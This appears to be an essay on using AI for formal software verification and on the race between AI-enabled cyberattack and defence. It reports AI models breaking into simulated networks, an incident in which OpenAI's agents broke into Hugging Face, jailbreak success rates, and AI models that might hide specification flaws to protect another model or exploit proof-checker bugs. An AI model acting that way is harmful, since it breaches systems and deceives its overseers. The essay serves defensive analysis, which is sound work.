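One of those projects concerns zlib, a compression library used in the Linux kernel and many devices. Lean (2026), a talk by the non-profit group that develops the Lean language, describes how a general-purpose AI model rewrote zlib in Lean without human help. The new version passed zlib's test suite, and the model proved that compressing and then decompressing any data up to a stated size limit returns the original.

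zlib has about 55,000 lines, so the formula above would put a proof by hand at roughly 600 person-years. The comparison is loose, because the model wrote a new program in a language suited to proofs and didn't verify the C code that devices actually run. The theorem also leaves something out. A "compressor" that returned its input unchanged, with a matching decompressor, would satisfy it perfectly. For evidence that the new program makes files smaller, or that other software can read them, people have to rely on the tests.

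Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to verify a safety checker for Move, a language for programs that handle cryptocurrency. He recorded 27 working days on the project, which came to 39,000 lines of Lean. His informed guess is that it would have taken five or six months without AI, which would make the speed-up about four or five times. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey still had to devise the new proof strategies.

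Microsoft is rewriting SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, in Rust and verifying it as it goes. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean, where engineers prove properties of the translation. They verify the code as ordinary programmers wrote it, including versions tuned for particular processors. Son Ho, who works on the project, claims that his team is "verifying code faster than we can write it."

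### Signal Shot

Signal Shot is an attempt to verify the Signal messaging protocol and the Rust code that implements it. The developers of Signal, the Lean group and the Beneficial AI Foundation, where Tegmark works, run it together. Bhargavan (2026), in *Software Verification in Lean*, calls it a challenge to the community. The plan, which Tegmark (2026), in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, presented in Paris that April, has several stages:

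- In the first stage, one group describes Signal's protocols and possible attackers mathematically and proves security properties. Another group translates individual Rust functions into Lean and proves that each does its job.
- The second stage connects the two, so that the security proofs apply to the code as well as to the description.
- The last stage covers long-running conversations and the way the protocols work together.

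People write the specifications, and AI agents can write the proofs. Lean checks that each proof is valid, and people check that it is readable and easy to maintain.

An example from the project shows why the specifications need care. Signal's cryptography uses numbers too large for one 64-bit slot, so the program spreads each number over five. It only needs the remainder after division by a certain prime, and a function regularly replaces a large number with a smaller one that has the same remainder. The specification requires that the remainder stay the same and that each of the five parts stay below a stated size. Without the size limit, a function that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the specification, and the parts might then grow in later calculations until they no longer fit in their slots.

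In his November talk, Tegmark said that Signal would be "the first ever formally verified messaging app". In April the project was still asking volunteers to fill in missing specifications and proofs. Some of Signal's code already has narrower proofs. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes how the company helped verify that new Signal code never stops with an unexpected error. This guarantee is useful, but a program can run without errors and still send a message to the wrong person.

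### Programmes with government money

Galois' *High Voltage* describes an attempt to verify about 1,200 lines of Linux in days or weeks. The code performs the opening exchange of WireGuard, which sets up encrypted connections for private networks and industrial control systems. The think tank RAND conceived and funded the project. Galois, a company that specialises in formal verification, is using established tools for C, while another company, Math, Inc., attempts the same proof in Lean. If they fail, they will publish what stopped them. The project would be a useful test because the code is already widely used and its developers didn't design it for proof. The earlier estimates of effort differ too much to help in judging the target. Work by hand would take 2.4 person-years at the linear rate, but less than four months by the quadratic formula.

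DARPA, which ran the helicopter tests, has a newer programme called PROVERS. As part of it, Collins Aerospace and several partners are building AI agents that design systems to run on seL4. According to the seL4 Foundation's summit programme, the agents write a model of the system, a contract for each component, the code and the tests, and people approve the properties and audit the results at set points. The agents work on software that runs on top of the kernel, while the kernel's own proof is still the work of people. In Britain, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme follows the approach of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which requires a proof to refer to an explicit model of the world.

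### Specifications that allow too much

All of these projects would reject a program with an invalid proof. A capable and hostile author would therefore look for a way to pass the check honestly and still do harm. The easiest way is through a weak specification. This one is meant for a program that sorts a list of numbers:

```
Sort(input: list of numbers) returns output: list of numbers
must satisfy: whenever i < j, output[i] ≤ output[j]
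program: output := []
```

If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns the empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. A correct checker must accept the proof. If the specification also requires the output to be as long as the input, a program can return all zeros. Requiring the same distinct values as well still allows [3, 3, 5] to become [3, 5, 5]. The specification has to say that each number appears exactly as many times in the output as in the input. Even then, it doesn't limit running time, so a program that took a century to sort ten numbers would satisfy it.

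A specification can also require nothing because its conditions can never be met. Suppose the specification for a pump controller requires correct behaviour "whenever the pressure is below 20 and above 60". No pressure meets that condition, so every program satisfies the specification. In a long specification, the two halves of the contradiction could be hundreds of lines apart.

Weak specifications are common even when nobody is hostile. Bursuc and colleagues checked a small random sample of their successful results by hand and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak. Another 15% were poor translations from another language.

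Random testing can catch many of these. A tester program generates inputs, tries various wrong outputs and reports any that the specification accepts. For the example above, it might try the empty list as the sorted version of [3, 1, 2] and find that the specification accepts it. Proofs and Intuitions' *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (2026) reports that such tests found missing requirements in 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks. A hostile author could still write a specification that makes an exception for one input, like Dijkstra's adder with a single wrong answer, and random tests would almost certainly miss it.

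### Axioms, checkers and the code around a proof

An axiom is a statement accepted without proof. If an author can add axioms, the proof may be worthless. Adding 0 = 1 makes everything provable, but a reader would spot that quickly. A subtler author might add an axiom that the pressure sensor never reports more than 200, then write a controller that fails at 250. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", that lets an author leave a step unproved.

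Axioms and placeholders in a proof are one of the easier problems to solve, because software can find all of them. Signal Shot's tools list each one with the reason for it, and people then have to decide whether the reasons are good. The benchmark's script rejected such shortcuts and stopped models from editing the specification. Bursuc and colleagues had also expected models to open a comment in one blank and close it in a later one, so that the checker would ignore the specification in between, but none did.

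The checker may have a flaw that lets it accept a false proof. In 2020, Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote that people had found about one critical bug a year in the core of Coq, a widely used proof system now called Rocq. Such bugs rarely mattered in practice because mathematicians don't try to get false proofs accepted. But if an AI system makes millions of attempts to prove a false theorem, it can succeed only by finding a flaw in the checker, and it could do so without intending to cheat.

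Lean users can guard against a bug in one proof checker by using several. Programmers have written independent versions of Lean's core in C++, Rust and Lean, and a public website runs them against one another. *Why Lean?* (de Moura, 2026) notes that engineers can export a proof and check it separately. The checkers may share some mistakes, as separately written programs often do, and a flaw in the logic itself would affect them all. But most bugs occur in only one program, so a false proof that exploits a bug in one checker is unlikely to pass another.

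These safeguards are weakest in Dafny, the language in which the AI models did best. Dafny has no small core that checks each step of a proof, so its users have to trust the solver and all the software that translates programs for it. The models' scores of 82% in Dafny and 27% in Lean therefore don't represent equally strong guarantees. Velvet, a tool that works much like Dafny but inside Lean, may narrow the gap. The Lean group reports that Velvet ran faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 test programs, but it calls the results preliminary and has a vested interest in them.

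An author who can't get a flaw past the checker can put it in code that the proof doesn't cover. Engineers who prove something about a Lean translation of a Rust program also rely on the translator being correct. In another project described in the seL4 Foundation's programme, Galois verified an existing network card driver. The engineers replaced the calls to seL4 with stand-ins that had minimal specifications and worked out the card's behaviour from the manufacturer's data sheet. Researchers at UNSW Sydney warn that data sheets are often incomplete or wrong, so they are trying to extract the specification from the device's circuit design, which they can do only when they have it.

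### Who owns the specification

People can write the specification themselves, as in Signal Shot, or approve a draft and record its hash before the AI starts work on the program. Several people should have to approve any later change to the specification, as with the software updates discussed earlier.

Reading the specification of a large system is a lot of work. seL4's abstract specification had about 4,900 lines for 8,700 lines of C. At the same ratio, a specification for Linux would have over 22 million lines. Reading it at 300 lines an hour would take 75,000 hours, or about 40 person-years. That is tiny compared with 80,000 person-years of proof, but no one person could remember all of it, and gaps between distant parts would be easy to miss.

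A second AI model could help by attacking the specification. The owner would ask it for the most harmful program that still meets every requirement, along with a proof that it does. If the model succeeds, the checker confirms the proof and the owner knows what to fix, without having to trust this model either. If it finds nothing, the owner learns much less, because the model may be too weak or may be hiding flaws to protect the first one. Asking several models from different developers would make it less likely that flaws are being hidden.

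### Old languages and concurrent programs

A proof about a program needs a precise mathematical meaning for every instruction, and some programming languages lack one. Banks and governments still run a great deal of software written in COBOL, a language from around 1960 that suppliers have each extended in their own way. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes a 1990s attempt to define the language, which its developers said applied to only "40% of COBOL".

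AI could translate the old programs into a modern language, but engineers would need the missing definition of the original to prove that the translation is faithful. They could instead run both versions on years of recorded transactions and compare the results. This would test the translation without proving it faithful, and it would also carry over the old program's mistakes.

Concurrent programs, which do several things at once, add another difficulty because a proof has to cover every order in which their steps could happen. The order can affect the result. If two processor cores each add 1 to a counter that contains 4, and both read the 4 before either writes its answer, the counter ends at 5 instead of 6. Two programs of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three can interleave in more than 5 trillion.

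The same essay is too pessimistic in saying that researchers lack frameworks for reasoning about such systems, since AWS verified the locks in its Nitro Isolation Engine. But it is right that the ordinary multicore version of seL4 has no proof. Riverside Research has built a prototype that avoids much of the problem by running the kernel on only one core. Programs on the other cores send it their requests, so only one copy of the kernel's code runs at a time. The prototype has only the basic functions so far, and a single core could become a bottleneck on a busy server.

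### Which programs to verify first

Whole operating systems are out of reach for now, so the essay suggests starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, such as SQLite, a database found in phones and browsers, and Firecracker, which runs virtual machines for AWS. Even these would be large projects. Assuming a tenfold speed-up from AI, the quadratic formula gives 200 person-years for 100,000 lines, or five years for a team of 40. The zlib result suggests that this estimate may be too high for programs that an AI can rewrite from scratch.

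Data centres that run AI are another candidate. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design that uses formal methods selectively. The design divides the data centre into separate areas, connects some of them with one-way links, and requires formally verified protocols for data passing between areas. Verifying those protocols is much less work than verifying everything inside each area.

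Owners also have to install the verified software. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified program for encrypting internet connections, but most websites and applications kept using the unverified OpenSSL. miTLS uses different commands from OpenSSL, so developers would have had to rewrite their applications to use it. An AI system could probably write a version that accepts OpenSSL's commands. Waterworks operators might still wait years to install it, since many hesitate to install even urgent security patches on equipment that must never stop.

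## Whether defences can be built before they are needed

Verified software protects nobody until owners install it, and attackers' tools keep improving while they wait. For any component, let B be the date when an AI can break it cheaply enough for an attack to pay, and R the date when a defence that stops the attack is in use. If R is later than B, the component is exposed for a period of

E = R − B.

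If a defence is in place before an attacker can break the component, there is no period of exposure. When an attacker can break it depends on who the attacker is, because a company's newest model may be able to do so months before criminals can download a model that can do the same.

### A library and a power-plant controller

Suppose a new AI model, which only its developer can use, finds a way to break two components on the same day. Five months later, criminals can download an open-weight model with the same skill, so for them B is month 5. One component is a library that reads image files and sits inside thousands of applications. The other is a controller chip, with built-in software, that an operator uses at several power plants. These durations are invented, in months:

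| Step | Image library | Power-plant controller |
|---|---|---|
| Write and test the replacement | 0.5 | 6 |
| Review by maintainers or regulators | 2 | 18 |
| Manufacture | 0 | 12 |
| Installation | 3.5 | 36 |
| Total (R) | 6 | 72 |
| Exposure to criminals (R − 5) | 1 | 67 |

The library takes 3.5 months to install because application makers have to adopt the new version and users then have to update. The operator can replace a controller only during a scheduled shutdown, which each plant has every 18 months. It first tries the new controller at one plant, where the next shutdown may be 18 months away, and then installs it at the other plants in the following round of shutdowns.

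An AI that wrote software ten times faster would save the library's users about two weeks, which isn't enough to close the gap. Halving the review time would close it exactly. For the controller, faster programming would cut the exposure only from 67 months to about 62, because the schedule depends mainly on the wait for shutdowns, which programmers can't shorten.

Real owners have further reasons to be slow. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, an essay advising philanthropists, mentions American rules on updating medical devices, fear of lawsuits, and equipment that has to keep working with other companies' products. Some owners would rather tolerate a continuing break-in than an interruption. Hardware takes even longer to change. Harris and Harris (2025) warn in *America's Superintelligence Project* that essential infrastructure takes years to deliver, as would moving the supply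 chains for AI data centres to the United States.

But the operator can stop the attack without waiting for a new controller. If it disconnects the old one from the office network in month 3 and sends readings out through a one-way link, R for attacks over the network is 3, and the exposure is zero. Someone could still bring in an infected memory stick, so the controller is still worth replacing. This is a strong argument for doing crude physical work before elegant engineering.

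### The attackers' pace

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks attackers' progress by the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, measured in the time a human expert would need. The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in small test systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months.

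Suppose that breaking the controller requires a model that can handle tasks 16 times as long as those today's best model can handle. That is four doublings, which would take 32 months at the older rate but less than 19 at the newer one. A replacement that takes 30 months would arrive two months early at the older rate and about 11 months late at the newer one.

Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. It is unclear by how much, because they solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, and only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more. AISI also limits how much text a model can process per task, so its results understate what the models can do. A separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, estimated from 291 tasks that the doubling time since 2024 has been 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months,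 safety researchers find*. The two estimates are close enough that a fluke is unlikely, though neither team claims to know whether the trend will continue.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a chain of 32 steps to take over a small, undefended company network. Human experts would need about 20 hours to complete it, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the chain in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

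The newest result, from 1 December 2026, is on Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI spent five months building, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra also solved it in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Testing a similar network against GPT-5.6 Sol would not have warned its owner that the next model would get in every time.

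Zero Energy was easier than a well-run real network in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats:

- The models had their safeguards against misuse switched off.
- The network had automated protection but no people or AI watching for intruders.
- One Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off, for technical reasons.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected servers more easily than AISI had intended.

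However, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggested that many real company networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies without human help.

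OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion three months earlier about GPT-6 Astra, which *Path to Astra* (2026) designated the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can either develop working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. In OpenAI's tests, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. This was OpenAI's assessment of its own product, but Zero Energy gives it some independent support.

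OpenAI restricts who can use Astra for such work, so most criminals will have to wait for an open-weight equivalent. AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones through most of 2025. Haigh now puts the gap at 4 to 6 months and expects open models with skills like Astra's during 2027.

Criminals already use weaker models. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* describes how attackers tried to break into the water system serving more than five million people in the Monterrey area of Mexico, with help from Claude and GPT models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

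### How many flaws get fixed

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. In a DARPA contest that ended in 2025, seven teams built AI systems to search software in which the organisers had planted 70 flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reports that the teams found 54 of them (77%) and patched 43, at about $152 per fix. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37%.

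Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had similar success with real software. According to Galois, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in one month in 2026 with the help of Mythos and other models, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Unlike most projects, Mozilla has both paid engineers who know the code and software that can install its own updates.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it also launched Project Glasswing, a coalition of technology and security companies that would use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar one. At that point, maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found. Many had only just received the reports, so the figure is weak evidence of how the project eventually went, but it shows how quickly a model can create a backlog.

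OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has published more useful figures. By August 2026, OpenAI had used AI and human experts to review 41 open-source projects:

| Stage | Number | Share of issues found |
|---|---|---|
| Issues found | 858 | 100% |
| Patches written | 263 | 31% |
| Patches accepted by the projects' maintainers | 143 | 17% |

The 17% figure probably underestimates the share of real flaws that maintainers will fix, because some of the 858 issues may be harmless or duplicates, and maintainers may have accepted more patches since. But an accepted patch still has to reach users, and the table doesn't count installations. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours.

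Maintainers' time is the scarce resource. Patch Day Alert's *Daybreak shipped without a single number of its own* reports that in January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after he received seven AI-generated reports in a week, none of which described a real vulnerability. By then anyone could produce in minutes a plausible report that a volunteer might need hours to check.

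In June, OpenAI started an offshoot of Daybreak to reduce this burden. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) explains that security engineers review the AI's findings before maintainers see them, and that curl was among the first projects to join. Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* reports that the programme found hundreds of potential issues and produced dozens of accepted fixes in its first five days. OpenAI has committed $17 million in model credits and direct support but doesn't say how much of that pays for people's time.

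### When both sides search harder

AI makes looking for flaws less work for both attackers and defenders. In their 2019 article *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when both sides of a conflict invest more, attackers often gain at first and defenders gain later.

A simple model shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find a share p of them, independently. The defender manages to fix a share r of the flaws it finds before anyone attacks. The attacker can then use

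100 × p × (1 − r × p)

flaws on average.

| Share each side finds (p) | All found flaws fixed (r = 1) | Half fixed (r = 0.5) | One in six fixed (r = 0.17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 | 46 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 | 76 |
| 100% | 0 | 50 | 83 |

If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, the attacker does best when each side finds half of the flaws. Beyond that point, more searching by both sides helps the defender, because the attacker is less and less likely to know of a flaw that the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe this pattern.

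The turning point is at p = 1/(2r). When r is 0.5, the attacker's total stops growing only when both sides find every flaw. If r is lower, meaning the defender fixes fewer than half of the flaws it finds, the attacker's total keeps growing as searching improves, so better AI never starts to work in the defender's favour. Daybreak's 17% isn't a measurement of r, for the reasons above, but many small projects may well have an r below 0.5.

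In the model, the two sides search independently. If they use the same AI models, they will probably find many of the same flaws. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* repeats a third-hand rumour that when one seller of exploits finds a new flaw, a dozen others find it within a day or two. If both sides always found the same flaws, the attacker could use 100 × p × (1 − r) flaws. Overlap helps a defender who fixes flaws quickly, but not one who only records them.

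### Patching and rebuilding

A good argument for using AI to find and patch flaws is that defenders have access to the code first. A company can run the best available model on its code before release, using the source and design documents, whereas an attacker often sees only the finished product. The company also chooses the release date, and so decides when attackers can start examining the product.

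Galois, which sells formal verification, replies that an attacker needs only one flaw that defenders have missed. It expects patching to go on forever and wants engineers to prove that whole classes of flaw can't exist.

Whether endless patching is tolerable depends on how many new flaws programmers add. Suppose a program starts with 400 flaws, and each month its owners remove half of them and its programmers add 20. The number falls quickly at first but settles at 40, where the owners remove 20 a month and the programmers add 20. If an AI checks new code before release and catches 90% of the new flaws, only 2 get in each month and the number settles at 4. Patching never ends in either case, but the second leaves attackers far fewer flaws to find. That may be good enough for a photo-sharing website, but not for the kernel that separates an AI model from the rest of a data centre, where a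 single flaw could let the model through.

Owners can also rewrite old code instead of repairing it. DARPA's TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust) funds tools that automatically convert C programs into Rust, a memory-safe language. IFP's *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025) urged the US government to invest in automated code rewriting before superhuman AI hackers exist. The think tank later published a more detailed plan, the Great Refactor, for a new organisation that would secure 100 million lines of important open-source code by 2030 for about $100 million.

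That is only a dollar a line, far less than a programmer would charge. But if Haigh is right about open-weight models, criminals will have Astra's skills up to three years before the deadline. The plan could still do a lot of good if the organisation rewrote the most exposed libraries first. Even then, a program translated into Rust would keep its other mistakes, and somebody would have to confirm that the new version still did what users relied on.

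Specialists disagree about this last problem. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* calls it "foolish" to pay a few start-ups to have AI generate verified replacements for popular programs. Much of what an old program is supposed to do appears only in emails, bug reports and its developers' memories. An AI system that sees only the code can't tell which behaviour is deliberate, so it may prove that the replacement meets the wrong specification.

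Chlipala, who argued that proofs of correctness exclude unknown attacks, replied in the comments that this won't matter much in the long run. His example is a control program in an old nuclear plant whose designers have retired. Working out exactly what the program should do is hazardous, so he would have AI redesign the whole plant to meet a simpler specification about producing electricity safely. He also wants developers to regenerate all their code regularly, using the best current methods.

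Chlipala may be right about where engineering is heading, but a new nuclear plant takes far longer to build than a new controller, so his solution raises R in the earlier example from years to perhaps decades. The old plant needs some other protection in the meantime.

Another commenter suggested proving properties that are easy to state. Nobody can write a full specification of Linux, but "no program in the sandbox can write to any file outside of it" is short and useful. An AI could then look for a small set of changes to Linux that make this statement provable. This seems the most promising compromise, because engineers don't have to recover the intentions behind 40 million lines of code. The limited guarantee could also be ready years before a complete rewrite.

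### Getting defensive tools first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, argued in 2023 that people should speed up technologies that favour defence instead of speeding up or slowing down technology as a whole. He called this d/acc, where the "d" stands for "defensive", "decentralised", "democratic" and "differential". One of his examples is secure software, which appeals to him because it makes people safer without giving any government or company power over them.

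The research group Forethought applied a similar idea to AI in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt. They argue that some uses of AI could help people avoid catastrophes, and that funders can make those uses available sooner by collecting training data, building software around existing models, setting aside computing power and removing obstacles to adoption. Because AI changes so fast, having a useful tool even a few months earlier could make a large difference.

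Building defences early is difficult because attack and defence rely on the same abilities. Someone who wants to repair a flaw has to understand how an attacker would use it. Mythos Preview both finds flaws and writes exploits for them. Writing a proof takes much of the same reasoning about what a program can do, so training a model to be much better at verifying kernels would probably make it better at attacking them. Developers therefore can't count on advancing only the defensive abilities of a general model.

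Some tools help defenders more than attackers. A library of specifications or a verified parser for image files is of little use to an attacker, whoever wrote it. Software that turns a model's findings into tested patches mainly helps people who are allowed to change the code. Developers can also give defenders access first. OpenAI gave Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders later.

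That separation is imperfect. OpenAI reports that, in one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once 59% of the time. The real chance should be lower because OpenAI also monitors suspicious accounts and runs separate programs to detect misuse.

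The advantage also ends when an open-weight model catches up, which currently takes four to six months. That is slightly less than the time needed to replace the image library in the earlier example, though a little help with reviewing would have made it enough. It would cover less than a tenth of the 72 months for the power-plant controller. Giving defenders early access is therefore sensible for software that updates quickly, but most of the benefit depends on what they install before everyone else has the same tool.

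### Buying time

If some replacements can't arrive any sooner, the remaining option is to delay B. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and international cooperation.

OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks and held back a larger training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links these delays to evidence about Astra's abilities and to the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. OpenAI used the time to improve isolation, monitoring and the training that teaches models to respect limits. This made its own laboratory safer, but two weeks is too short for power plants or waterworks to change anything.

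A longer pause would help more. If every developer, including those who release open-weight models, paused for a year, criminals would get the model in month 17 instead of month 5. The image library would no longer be exposed, and the controller's exposure would fall from 67 months to 55. That is a bigger reduction than the controller gets from speeding up its programmers with AI, which saved only about five months because most of the schedule doesn't depend on AI. But the controller's gain disappears if its operator responds to the pause by starting work a year later.

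Opponents of slowing point out that not everyone would stop. If only one company pauses and its rivals are five months behind, they catch up in five months, and B hardly moves. Harris and Harris apply this argument to countries. They think the United States has to balance control of AI against speed, and that China building superintelligent AI first would be far worse than the downsides of their own plan. They also believe that China can steal American companies' work. If so, a slower American frontier might slow China too, at least until Chinese developers could lead on their own.

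A pause would also delay better tools for defenders. This matters less for tools that find flaws, because today's models already find more than maintainers can handle. The objection is stronger for proof tools, since a model that could easily verify large programs might improve security more than a year of patching.

An international agreement would address the worry about rivals if the parties could check that everyone complied. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he will put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he hopes for a global agreement. In 2025, Buterin proposed that the world cut the computing power available for AI by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical time, but only if milder measures seemed inadequate. This would require controls in the chips, which would take years to install.

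### What to fund first

Funding does little to shorten a component's exposure unless it goes to the step that is holding up the others. For the image library, a funder would do better to pay for reviewers than for another tool that finds flaws. For the power-plant controller, a funder could pay now for both one-way links and the regulator's review of the new design, because the slowest work needs to start early.

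*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* gives the most detailed advice. Its main proposals are:

- Fellowships on several continents, since banks and hospitals everywhere need protection.
- An online course of two to three months that teaches ordinary software engineers to use AI-assisted verification and to recognise worthless proofs.
- Experts whom companies and cities can borrow to make one of their systems more secure.
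- Public contests in which attackers test increasingly well-protected systems.
- Libraries of specifications that many projects can reuse.
- Rewards for people who find flaws in proof checkers and similar tools.

Chlipala would give more to university research groups. He bets that individual American groups produce more well-trained people for this work than all the AI safety fellowships combined. He may be right about the quality of the training, but a student who starts a doctorate in 2027 will probably finish after 2030. Existing researchers could help sooner, and the essay suggests a seasonal school to teach them how to use AI.

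IFP concentrates on work that companies have little reason to pay for themselves. Besides code rewriting, it recommends prizes for AI chips and enclosures that resist physical tampering and side-channel attacks. It also recommends that the US defence department build a data centre where researchers could test ways to protect AI models from the most capable state hackers. In June 2025, IFP wrote that no existing AI training centre could withstand even those hackers' routine attacks. Both projects would take years, so the argument about the exposure period implies that they should start early.

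Rewards for finding flaws in proof tools are probably the easiest of these proposals to start quickly. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* reports an informal test in which an advanced AI model was used to attack five popular tools (Z3, Rocq, Kani, Verus and ACL2). The model found confirmed flaws in all of them except ACL2 that could make the tool accept something false. Anyone planning to have AI write millions of proofs would want those flaws fixed before relying on the results.
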